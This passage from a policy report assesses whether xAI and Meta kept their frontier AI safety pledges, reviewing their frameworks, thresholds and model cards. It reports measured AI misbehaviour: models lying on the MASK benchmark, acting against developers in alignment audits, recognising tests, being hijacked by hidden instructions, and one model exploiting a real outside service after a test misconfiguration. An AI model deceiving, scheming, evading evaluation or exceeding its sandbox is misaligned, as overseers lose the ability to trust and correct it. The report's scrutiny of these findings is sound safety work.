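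xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the model's release. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 60 per cent on the text questions of the virology test through its programming interface (API) and 71 per cent in the web version. On a benchmark that asks the model to find a mistake in a laboratory protocol, it scored 47 per cent through the API and 44 per cent in the web version, against 38.4 per cent for human experts. xAI described biology as its area of highest concern and said it had deployed filters for biological and chemical weapons.

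Those filters do not seem to have been working in July. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tested Grok 4 soon after its release and found "no meaningful safety guardrails". Zach Stein-Perlman, whose early analysis of the pledge appears above, later came to the same view. For more than a month, the public had access to a model with expert-level scores in virology, weak protection against misuse and no published evidence about either. This is a clearer failure of paragraph VII, the transparency promise, than Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

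xAI was more open about its system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. Users had found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had changed the prompts to stop this and shared the details on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Grok 4 card links to a public collection of the prompts for the company's consumer products. The practice has real value in xAI's case because the company relied on those prompts as a main safeguard. Anyone could read the instructions that were supposed to keep Grok honest and make it refuse dangerous requests.

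### The August 2025 framework

xAI published the Grok 4 card on the same date as its first framework without a draft label. xAI kept the draft's definition of a catastrophe: more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The company pays special attention to requests that carry a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event.

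xAI can use this definition to identify requests of concern, but it cannot serve as a threshold for a model, because the framework gives no method for deciding whether Grok has become capable of contributing to a hundred deaths and specifies no action if it has. The thresholds are two separate tests, which xAI calls its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment.

The first test concerns biology and chemistry. xAI wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and accepts a model that answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted ones. The restricted questions cover five stages of making a weapon at which xAI tries to block help: planning, evading supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding how a pathogen's traits can change, and laboratory methods. The list is specific, and xAI drew it up with outside experts, including some from RAND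 and the US standards agency NIST.

Stein-Perlman observed that xAI did not specify whether the test's limit applies when users attempt "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. He also argued that a fixed list of questions is a poor measure of the risk from determined attackers, because someone who finds one reliable jailbreak can keep using it. According to his post, Grok 4 still answered a direct request for a method of making the nerve agent sarin about a week after xAI published the framework, but refused by the time he wrote.

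For cyberattacks, xAI relied on outside tests in which its models did worse than human professionals, so it used only its ordinary refusal policy. It did not test for radiological or nuclear weapons, reasoning that governments keep the necessary information secret and control the materials. Stein-Perlman thought Grok 4 was probably safe in this respect, but pointed out that by the same reasoning every future model would be safe too.

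The finished framework was weaker than the draft in several places. xAI removed the placeholder limits on the six knowledge benchmarks without replacing most of them, and dropped the rule that safeguards are adequate only when scores stay within the thresholds. It no longer promised a risk owner for each area. In an emergency, xAI "may" notify the police or shut a system down, whereas the draft used "would". The trusted users who could receive otherwise forbidden answers now included large corporate customers as well as safety auditors.

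The loss of the capability threshold for biology matters less than it seems. Stein-Perlman conceded that the threshold was unnecessary once xAI accepted that Grok was already dangerous without safeguards, so the question was whether the safeguards worked. The missing threshold for cyberattacks matters more, because xAI argued that its model was not yet dangerous in that area. Grok 4 solved 43 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark for which the draft had suggested a limit of 30 per cent, and xAI did not explain what score would worry it.

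### The MASK threshold

The second test is for loss of control. xAI accepts a model for deployment if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). Hendrycks co-authored the test.

MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, testers put the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, then ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what it otherwise treats as true. If its neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them, that answer counts as a lie. In an example from Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo who must persuade tourists that a visit is a unique experience. A tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

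Stein-Perlman's main objection is that the most dangerous kind of misaligned model would pass. Such a model has its own goals but behaves well during testing so that people will trust and deploy it. A benchmark of visible behaviour can't distinguish it from a safe model. He also thinks MASK measures the wrong kind of lie. The zoo assistant lies because its instructions push it to put helpfulness before honesty, which has little to do with whether a model would act against its developers for its own reasons.

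He also thought the number was far too high, even if the test were relevant. The half that does not count as lying includes evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no settled belief, as well as honest answers. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and was honest on only 14 per cent. Training models to do well on MASK also makes the score less informative, and a perfectly honest model may still have dangerous aims.

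He argues convincingly that a pass proves almost nothing. xAI partly conceded this in its framework, where it warned that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. There is still a modest case for keeping some threshold of this kind, because a model that lies readily under slight pressure is also likely to be a poor source of information about its own behaviour. A bad score would therefore be a reason for concern, even if a good one is no reassurance. That would justify using MASK as one warning among several, but not as the only published condition for loss of control, and a limit of half is hard to defend on any reading.

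xAI then failed to meet even that limit. A week or so after publishing the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, and reported in the model card that it had been dishonest on 71.9 per cent of the MASK questions. The company justified the release on the grounds that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous subjects and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

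The framework lets xAI release a particular type of model when the benefits outweigh the risk that a benchmark reveals, and this clause could have covered the decision. But xAI never acknowledged that it had missed its own threshold. The explanation is also odd, because programming agents can act on real computer systems, which makes them an important case for loss of control.

### Security claims and a deleted reference

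In the same framework, xAI stated that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. The draft had presented this only as an intention. Stein-Perlman found the claim implausible and said that even Google does not claim to be that secure. xAI gave no evidence for the claim. He argued that it could easily have done so by letting an auditor comment publicly or by publishing redacted results of simulated break-ins.

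He pointed to two incidents. On the day of the claim, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. The next week, Musk said that an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code repository. The published conversations are weak evidence, because xAI released user data by mistake and nobody had to break in. The second incident is stronger evidence, because if one engineer could take the code, a motivated outsider probably could too, by bribing or threatening an employee. Neither incident shows that anyone stole the weights of a Grok model.

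Stein-Perlman also noticed that xAI had edited the Grok 4 card. The original version said that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had evaluated the model. The institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, similar to the risk from other leading models. On 21 or 22 August, xAI deleted the passage without changing the card's date. It kept the reassuring claim that "third-party testing" had found Grok's hacking abilities to be below those of a professional.

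The reason for the deletion is unknown, and the institute may have asked for it. Even so, the deletion seems inconsistent with paragraph VIII of the pledge, in which companies promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models.

### The rewrites of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025, largely to comply with a new Californian law. It adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is broader than the earlier one in two ways. The human toll falls from more than a hundred deaths to death or serious injury for more than fifty people. The definition also covers an AI system that evades its developer's control, or that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

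xAI left both numerical thresholds unchanged, including the MASK limit that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed to meet. It repeated its promise to "add additional thresholds" but added none. The improvements were in how xAI would carry out the framework. Risk owners would audit compliance periodically, and the company would review risks such as a model evading oversight before using the model extensively in-house. The review addressed one of Stein-Perlman's complaints, that the August text did not cover internal use. xAI also added some detail to its security claim, listing encryption of weights, access limited by job role, and real-time monitoring, but it did not add outside verification.

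The June 2026 version is much longer and follows the vocabulary of the European Union's code of practice. xAI (2026) divides its risks into four areas, of which harmful manipulation is new. It promises a full assessment of its leading models at least once a year and smaller assessments after events such as a new release or a serious incident. On cyber risk, the company relied in 2025 on Grok's weakness. It now accepts that leading models can give attackers meaningful help, and it adds filters and monitoring to its refusal training.

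In the rewrite, xAI also promises for the first time to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. The commitment now covers development, as paragraph IV of the pledge requires.

But xAI removed both published thresholds in the same document. It now decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing unpublished "risk tiers" for each area. It gives no reason for dropping the earlier numbers, although the pledge requires companies to explain such changes. Outsiders learned that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed the MASK limit only because the limit and the score were both public. They could not detect a similar failure under the June text.

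On loss of control, the rewrite partly meets Stein-Perlman's criticism. xAI has dropped MASK from the framework and now describes a wider set of methods, including simulated deployments and tests of AI agents in sealed environments. It also plans to monitor models after release. These measures are closer to what he recommended, but xAI doesn't specify a result from any of them that would stop a release, so the old, bad threshold has no visible replacement.

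xAI's answer on security is also partial. It now says it follows a US government standard for protecting sensitive information and undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls work over time. These audits provide some of the independent checking that Stein-Perlman asked for, but they cover ordinary business controls and do not establish whether a particular attacker could steal a model. Meanwhile, xAI has become more ambitious, promising to maintain a security goal that covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers.

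No version of xAI's framework sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, one of the two subjects on which all three early publishers have one. This is no longer a remote concern for the company. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes how an early version of the model spent five hours trying to make its own chat service run faster. The model worked through 297 possible improvements and submitted seven, three of which now run in the live product. The gains were small, at 1.5 per cent for one stage of processing and 3.1 per cent for another, but the company presents such work as a way to build stronger models sooner.

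### Model cards since Grok 4

xAI has published cards much more regularly since August 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and judged that model a low risk. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that the model answered 7 per cent of the harmful requests it should have refused in one mode and 5 per cent in the other. Grok 4 had answered almost none. These figures look like a breach of the one-in-twenty limit, but that limit applies to the separate set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. xAI gave no score on that set in the cards for Grok 4 or Grok 4.20, so there is no way to tell whether those models met it.

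The best of the cards is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April. The model was dishonest on 27 per cent of a modified version of the MASK benchmark, compared with 43 per cent for Grok 4. More importantly, xAI let outside testers check an early version for deception and scheming. It also ran an automated "alignment audit", in which one AI system places another in detailed scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, using a tool based on one from Anthropic. Grok 4.20 acted against xAI's interests in 4 per cent of the relevant scenarios, down from 12 per cent for Grok 4. The model remarked that it might be in a test about 9 per cent of the time, and xAI warned that it could suspect this without saying so.

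This was a serious attempt to address the problem Stein-Perlman had raised, and he had named alignment audits as one of the better approaches. The same card reports that Grok 4.20 carried out 30 per cent of the malicious tasks in a test of AI agents, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4 in its own card. Hidden instructions in the material it was reading hijacked Grok 4.20 in 33 per cent of attempts, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4. The benchmarks were the same, though the conditions may not have been identical. xAI did not print the older figures alongside the new ones, so readers would notice the difference only by comparing the cards.

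xAI did disclose another weakness. Because the model had become better at following its system prompt, it was also more likely to obey a prompt that encouraged misuse, and did so in 32 per cent of cases, twice Grok 4's rate. This weakens the case for relying on system prompts as a safeguard, since business customers can write their own.

By August 2026 xAI's safety reporting had become thinner and harder to verify. The Grok 4.6 model card has no alignment audit, and its "behaviors" section covers only flattery and results from the MASK honesty benchmark, regraded so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The model was dishonest 1.9 per cent of the time on this version. The regrading is sensible, because a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may simply be acting a part, but it means the figure can't be compared with the old limit of 50 per cent or with earlier models' scores.

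xAI also stated in this card that Grok 4.6 scored below the "safety thresholds" of its framework on dangerous knowledge, and it cited the June 2026 text. That text contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test, about three times the expert average and more than four times the example limit in the first draft. Either xAI has set a private limit above 67.4 per cent or it judges the result in some other way. Paragraph VII of the pledge lets companies withhold details that would increase risk, but it is difficult to see how publishing a pass mark for a well-known test would do so.

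The card does report good results for the safeguards. In xAI's tests, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous biology and chemistry request, and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0.04 per cent of the time. Outside evaluators also tested the model's hacking abilities with the restrictions removed. This is a substantial improvement on July 2025, when Grok 4 had little visible protection, though most of the evidence still comes from xAI.

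Grok 4.7 followed in September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported the company's claim that the model had set records on two tests of its ability to block dangerous biology and hacking requests. One of them, HackerBench, is xAI's internal benchmark. The company does not appear to have published a model card for Grok 4.7, its most capable model at the time.

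### Safety staff

Paragraph VI of the pledge commits companies to giving their frameworks enough resources. In 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had only a few safety staff, too few to do safety research or put demanding safeguards in place. No count for 2026 seems to be public, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Staff at xAI put considerable work into the Grok 4.20 card. But when Musk reorganised the company into four areas in February 2026, after two co-founders left, safety was not one of them, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The areas were the chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and an AI software business run by digital agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told staff. A safety team could still exist within those areas.

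In June 2026 a former engineer sued, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. He now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on TechCrunch, identifies him as Devin Kim and dates his departure to September 2025. Kim alleges that he repeatedly criticised xAI for neglecting safety while it developed Grok, and that he feared the model would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the report appeared.

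These are one side's allegations, and they don't show how many people work on safety now. But they are relevant to xAI's promise, in its August 2025 framework, to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. Kim left the company in September 2025.

### xAI on the three tests

xAI published a draft safety framework on the opening day of the Paris summit, narrowly meeting the Seoul deadline. It then missed its own deadline for updating the draft.

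On content, xAI has produced each of the main elements of the pledge at some point, but never all of them together. From August 2025 to June 2026 it had published thresholds but no commitment to stop development, and since then it has had the commitment but no thresholds. xAI deserves some credit for its 2025 numbers, because it published two figures that outsiders could cite against it, while the three early publishers put no figures in their main biological thresholds. One of xAI's figures was badly chosen, and the company has withdrawn both.

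xAI does worst on conduct. It released Grok 4 without a safety report, exceeded its only loss-of-control threshold within about a week of adopting it, and later claimed to meet thresholds that nobody outside the company can see. However, it has published several detailed model cards and many of its system prompts, and its chatbot's protection against misuse looks much stronger than it did in July 2025. It has also kept a framework in force and revised it twice, which puts it ahead of the signatories that never published one.

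## Meta

Meta became known in AI for its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. It has since rebuilt its AI unit under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and now develops a family of models called Muse. It has written a safety framework for each period. Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and presented it as part of its Seoul commitments. On 7 April 2026 it adopted a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta also issued a version 1.1 of the first framework, but the replacement's change log omits it.

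### Working backwards from a catastrophe

In 2025 Meta built its framework by starting from the disasters it wanted to prevent and working backwards, whereas most companies start from what a model can do. It named six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome it described one or more "threat scenarios", ways somebody might bring it about, and listed the abilities a model would need in order to help.

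One of the six outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill. In a corresponding scenario, a small group becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work. The relevant abilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and skill at explaining technical material to laypeople. Meta first tests whether a model has these abilities, and continues training if it doesn't. If the model has them, Meta runs more demanding studies to find out whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which Meta defines as meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

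Meta assigns the model one of three risk levels. At the "Moderate" level, the model gives no significant help beyond existing resources, and Meta may release it. At the "High" level, the model gives significant help but does not enable any scenario. Meta then promises not to release it, to restrict access to a core research team, and to reduce the risk to Moderate. Meta must stop development only at the "Critical" level, where the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment.

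Even a Critical rating was not necessarily final. Meta reasoned that each scenario covers just one essential step toward a disaster, so a model might overcome that obstacle but not others. The company would pause development and look for remaining barriers. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework, test the model again, and could lower its rating to High. The logic is sound, but this procedure let Meta change the criteria for a Critical rating after a model had met them, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. If no barrier remained, Meta could not develop the model further until it had identified adequate safeguards, a rule close to paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge.

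### Four conditions for counting a risk

Meta considers a risk under the framework only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the disaster and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently cause the outcome at that scale, with that type of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools.
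- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the damage at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

The conditions have a practical purpose, since a company can't test for a danger it can't describe. But they exclude many risks, including some that build slowly. Over ten years, for example, governments and companies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until nobody understands those systems well enough to take the decisions back. This risk fails the fourth condition because no step would be sudden and each would look reversible at the time. It may also fail the first, because nobody can simulate it. In its 2026 framework, Meta acknowledged that serious harms may unfold gradually or be partly repairable, but left them to other company processes, which have no published thresholds.

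Meta did not apply the conditions very strictly. One of its six outcomes is widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. Including scams was sensible for a company that runs messaging apps, but it is hard to see how the outcome meets the fourth condition, because victims of long-running fraud lose their money over weeks or months and some get part of it back.

The net-new condition had a more serious flaw. In 2025 Meta compared an outcome with what people could do using "existing tools and resources", without excluding other AI models. If a rival had already released a model that made an attack possible, the attack was arguably no longer net new, and Meta could have dropped it from the framework. In 2026 Meta fixed this by comparing outcomes with a world without general-purpose AI.

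### A model that makes a known attack easier

Suppose Meta trains a model that is very good at helping people break into a company's network, find valuable files and lock them for ransom. Skilled criminals already do this without AI. Meta recruits twenty moderately skilled hackers and gives each of them two weeks to break into a realistic copy of a well-defended network. Seven of the ten who have the model succeed, compared with two of the ten who work without it. The model uses no new technique, and it can't complete the attack alone.

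The nearest scenario in the 2025 framework is the complete automation of such a break-in, either in a short time or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. Meta must consider whether the scenario would occur without the model. Two hackers managed the break-in unaided, and the model can't automate the whole attack, so it doesn't uniquely enable the scenario and is not Critical. It gives significant help with the tasks, so the fairest rating is High. At that rating, Meta withholds the model and limits access but may continue training it. If the company adds filters that remove this help, the rating falls to Moderate and Meta may release the model.

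A less cautious reviewer could rate the same model Moderate from the start, reasoning that the scenario is full automation and the hackers did much of the work. Meta set no figure for "significant" help. It explained in a footnote that evaluation science could not yet supply definitive figures, and it left the final judgement to senior managers.

Critics object mainly to the word "uniquely". Even if all ten hackers with the model had succeeded, it would still have been rated only High, because skilled criminals can carry out the attack without it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for publishing as promised but found it unclear how to read "uniquely" if another model could do the same thing. Meta's definition makes the problem worse by referring to "this particular model", because if two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that the attack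 would happen without its own.

The line between High and Critical is also unclear. Five more hackers succeeded with the model than without it, and for them it made the difference between success and failure. Whether it "uniquely enabled" the attack depends on whether Meta considers only those five or every criminal in the world.

A High rating already blocks release, so the high bar for Critical does not directly expose the public. But it means Meta could keep training the model internally and begin work on a stronger successor, and the weights could be stolen.

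### The case for starting from outcomes

Meta's general method has real advantages, and none of this is a reason to reject it. The knowledge that helps someone make a weapon also helps others make vaccines, so a threshold based on knowledge alone would restrict many harmless models. If obtaining materials is the main obstacle for would-be attackers, a model with doctoral-level knowledge of chemistry may add little danger. Meta also argued that lists of capabilities go out of date faster than lists of outcomes as the technology develops, and that naming the worst outcomes helps a company concentrate on them.

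Other developers see merit in the approach. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which Meta belongs, notes that capability thresholds alone can miss how people would use a system after its release. But the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common type for biological risks. Capability thresholds measure risk less directly than an estimate of the risk itself, but they are much easier to test.

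Meta's main difficulty is that outcomes are hard to test. Nobody can stage a biological attack to see whether a model makes it possible, so the company has to test capabilities and then judge what would have happened without the model. Starting from outcomes helps in choosing what to test, but it is a poor way to decide when to stop. The method doesn't require the word "uniquely" in the trigger, though. Meta could have set a lower trigger with the same outcomes and scenarios, as it did in 2026.

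### Security at a "commercially practicable" price

At the High level, Meta promised security protections to prevent hacking or theft of the model, without qualification. At the Critical level, the one level where a thief might gain the means to cause a catastrophe, it promised them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

"Technically feasible" is a fair qualification, because no company can guarantee it will stop a determined state intelligence service. "Commercially practicable" is much harder to defend, because it makes the protection depend on what Meta alone decides it can afford. Paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge contains no exception for expense.

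The phrase probably mattered less in 2025 than it seemed to. Meta had promised to stop developing a Critical model, and locking away a model that hardly anyone is using is easy. Meta's 2026 framework keeps the phrase but allows development to continue under certain conditions. Meta writes there that strict limits on access to the weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a larger team has to work with the model. If the company wants to continue development, it has a commercial reason to relax those limits, and the phrase gives it room to do so.

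### The 2026 rewrite

The new framework changes both the trigger and the consequence at the two upper levels.

| Level | Trigger in 2025 | Consequence in 2025 | Trigger in 2026 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant help towards a scenario | Release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |
| High | Significant help, but does not enable a scenario | Do not release; reduce risk to Moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy only after validated safeguards reduce risk to Moderate or lower |
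| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Deploy on the same condition as High; develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

A model need only be a material factor in the outcome to "substantially contribute". The hypothetical hacking model would now fairly clearly be rated High, especially as Meta has also reworded the scenario to no longer require complete automation or an exceptionally well-defended target.

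Meta records in its change log that it replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the Critical level, six weeks after Anthropic gave up its own unconditional promise to pause. The change weakens Meta's commitment less than the new label suggests. Meta says it will continue developing a Critical model only if its assessments are complete and it has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. In 2025 it only had to identify such safeguards. Meta has also removed the procedure for adding a scenario and moving the model down a level, and it has no clause that relaxes its duties if rivals are careless.

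Meta's current wording is less clear than its 2025 instruction to stop. It does not define "acceptable levels," and an executive who wanted to keep training could rely on that phrase in the table instead of the stricter sentence in the text.

Meta's framework now covers more models. The introduction to the 2025 version covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its glossary covered only those that exceed them, so a company slightly behind its rivals could have exempted all its models. The framework now covers a model if it is likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models, is at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards, or was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

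Loss of control is a new risk area, which addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint that the first framework dealt only with misuse. Meta defines it as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It lists two outcomes, losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use, but not the disasters that could result. A model might, for example, behave well only when it recognises a test, or disable the software that monitors it.

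Meta tests for these dangers in two stages. If a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, the company runs harder evaluations, including research tasks typical of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta. It also watches for a general acceleration, such as models mastering new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication. Meta's 2026 framework therefore covers AI that speeds up AI research, which xAI's does not.

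Meta has also set numerical thresholds for some of its tests. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of simple hacking puzzles in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. For biology, an example standard requires the model to refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and at least 40 per cent when testers use a typical range of jailbreaks. The 40 per cent floor is low for a model that could help with a biological weapon. For loss of control, the example standards are a score of at least 40 per cent on the MASK honesty test and harmful behaviour in at most 50 per cent of cases on the Agentic Misalignment test. If Meta counts lies as xAI does, its MASK limit is even looser than the one Stein-Perlman criticised.

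The chief AI officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the risk level and approve releases, replacing an unnamed "leadership team". Naming the decision-makers helps, although the chief AI officer is also responsible for making Meta's models competitive. Meta also promises a preparedness report with each frontier release and, "as appropriate", summaries for authorities of the risks from its internal use of models. It is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches.

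Meta has also promised to publish a model specification, a document describing how it wants its models to behave on matters such as honesty, refusals and accepting shutdown. It has promised to then test each model against the specification and publish the results, but has set no deadline. In April 2026 the company was still assessing its models against an internal specification, so outsiders could see the scores but not the full specification.

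### The preparedness reports

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in the new family, in April 2026. It presented the new framework and the model's safety report together on 8 April, but the full *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. The framework requires a report "in a timely manner", which allows for such a gap. Meta had already given early versions to a small percentage of users, after a preliminary assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards on.

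Meta rated Muse Spark High for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. The model scored 49.7 per cent on the virology test that xAI also uses, more than twice the expert average. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a weapons scenario. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98 per cent of the dangerous requests in the biology test, above the example standard of 80 per cent.

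The assessment has gaps. Meta concentrated on known weapons and postponed a full study of novel ones until a later deployment required it, though it thought the model might pose similar risks with those. That was defensible while Muse Spark was available only in Meta's products. In July the company opened the next version to outside developers, and its summary of the biological results again gave a High rating only to outcomes involving known weapons.

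Muse Spark came close to failing one of Meta's new loss-of-control standards. It took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of cases on the Agentic Misalignment test, just under the example limit of 50 per cent, while comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero. Meta published that limit in the framework it presented alongside the model. There is no evidence that Meta chose the number to fit the result, but the limit looks too generous, since the company's newest model barely meets it and two rivals' models meet it easily.

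Meta was more open about the problem of models recognising tests. The independent testing group Apollo Research found that Muse Spark did so more often than any other model the group had examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in three of twenty evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Meta also conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could shape its answers to make the whole assessment look credible, and that behavioural tests cannot rule this out.

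In June, Meta's narrower *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covered a variant of the model. Meta's next major report, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), was dated 9 July. It again rated chemical and biological risks without safeguards as High, and added that Meta could not rule out the same level for cyberattacks.

Muse Spark 1.1 solved 97 per cent of a set of professional hacking challenges when given ten attempts at each, far above the 75 per cent that triggers harder tests under Meta's framework. In those tests it reproduced 59 per cent of a set of real software flaws, up from 43.5 per cent for its predecessor. But it built working exploits for only 5 of 869 known flaws within two hours, and completed a full network attack in one of ten scenarios, once in twenty attempts. Meta took the cautious view and added safeguards before release, though it could have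 tried to argue that such rare success did not justify a High rating.

Some earlier weaknesses had almost disappeared. The rate of harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent. On one benchmark, the success rate of attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading fell from 11.9 to 0.7 per cent. These results come mostly from Meta's own testing.

*Muse Spark 1.1*, a page in the public AI Incident Database, describes an incident involving the same model the following month. During a cybersecurity test that Meta ran with the testing company Irregular, a misconfiguration reportedly gave the model internet access, and it exploited a vulnerability in a real outside service. Meta had rated loss of control "moderate or lower" a month earlier. The incident shows that Meta's test environment failed to contain the model, but not that the model was trying to escape.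 In the framework, Meta lists loss of containment only among emerging risks that it does not yet formally assess. Meta also says it would update a preparedness report if a model were involved in a major incident, but it does not define "major".

On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models so far and linked to a report on them.

### Open weights under a framework

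A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later. Users can also remove its safeguards by running it without Meta's filters or retraining it until it no longer refuses requests. A framework can still bind such a company, but nearly all of its requirements have to apply before release.

In 2025 Meta said it would consider the planned type of release when assessing a model, and that it intended to keep releasing models openly. In 2026 it specified that, if it is considering an open release, it will train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, and test the safeguards against people who can retrain the model. It also said it will update a model's preparedness report before or after a move from closed to open release, since the change alters the risk.

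If applied honestly, these rules would make it very difficult to publish the weights of a model like Muse Spark. Its rating fell from High to "moderate or lower" partly because of systems that monitor how people use Meta's service, and those systems don't work when people run the model on their own computers. Meta also left malicious retraining out of its tests because it explicitly assumed that users would not have access to the weights. The published assessment therefore supports only a closed release.

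Meta's recent releases are consistent with that. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had opened a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, kept the flagship closed, and not said what it would do with Muse Wonder. Safety may not be the reason, since a company that sells access to a model also has a commercial motive to keep the weights. The real test would come if Meta decided to open a model it had rated High, because it would then have to show that its safeguards survive retraining.

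### Did Meta keep its promise?

Meta published its 2025 framework a week before the deadline. It had every main element of the pledge, but it set a Critical threshold that a model could hardly ever reach. The 2026 version is better on most points, with lower triggers, some numbers and named decision-makers. It is still weak on security at the Critical level and unclear about when development must stop. The rewrite was not purely voluntary. Although Meta had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, a Californian law, which also prompted xAI's December 2025 revision, has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework since 1 January 2026.

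On 8 April 2026 Meta presented a model that it had rated High, together with a revised framework that changed the rule for such models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old rules might also have allowed the release, because they required Meta to reduce a High model's risk to Moderate and allowed it to release Moderate models. But they also included a statement that Meta would not release a High model externally, and the company removed that statement when it would have been inconvenient.

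Even so, Meta's conduct has been much better than xAI's. It gave its own models unfavourable ratings, explained which safeguards changed those ratings, and published results that made it look worse than its competitors. It also accepted safeguards that made its products somewhat less useful. With them on, the fast mode of its chatbot refused 30.3 per cent of harmless cybersecurity questions.

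## Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI have not published safety frameworks, so outsiders cannot criticise them in the same detail as xAI and Meta, which have. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models and now calls itself Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three had published a framework by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July review that graded nine leading developers, lists Z.ai as a signatory with no published framework. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. It did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI.

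Z.ai's signature mattered in 2024 because no other Chinese company had signed. Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit. He hoped that more of them would sign in Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western companies. Two more signed, but neither published a framework.

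### What Z.ai discloses

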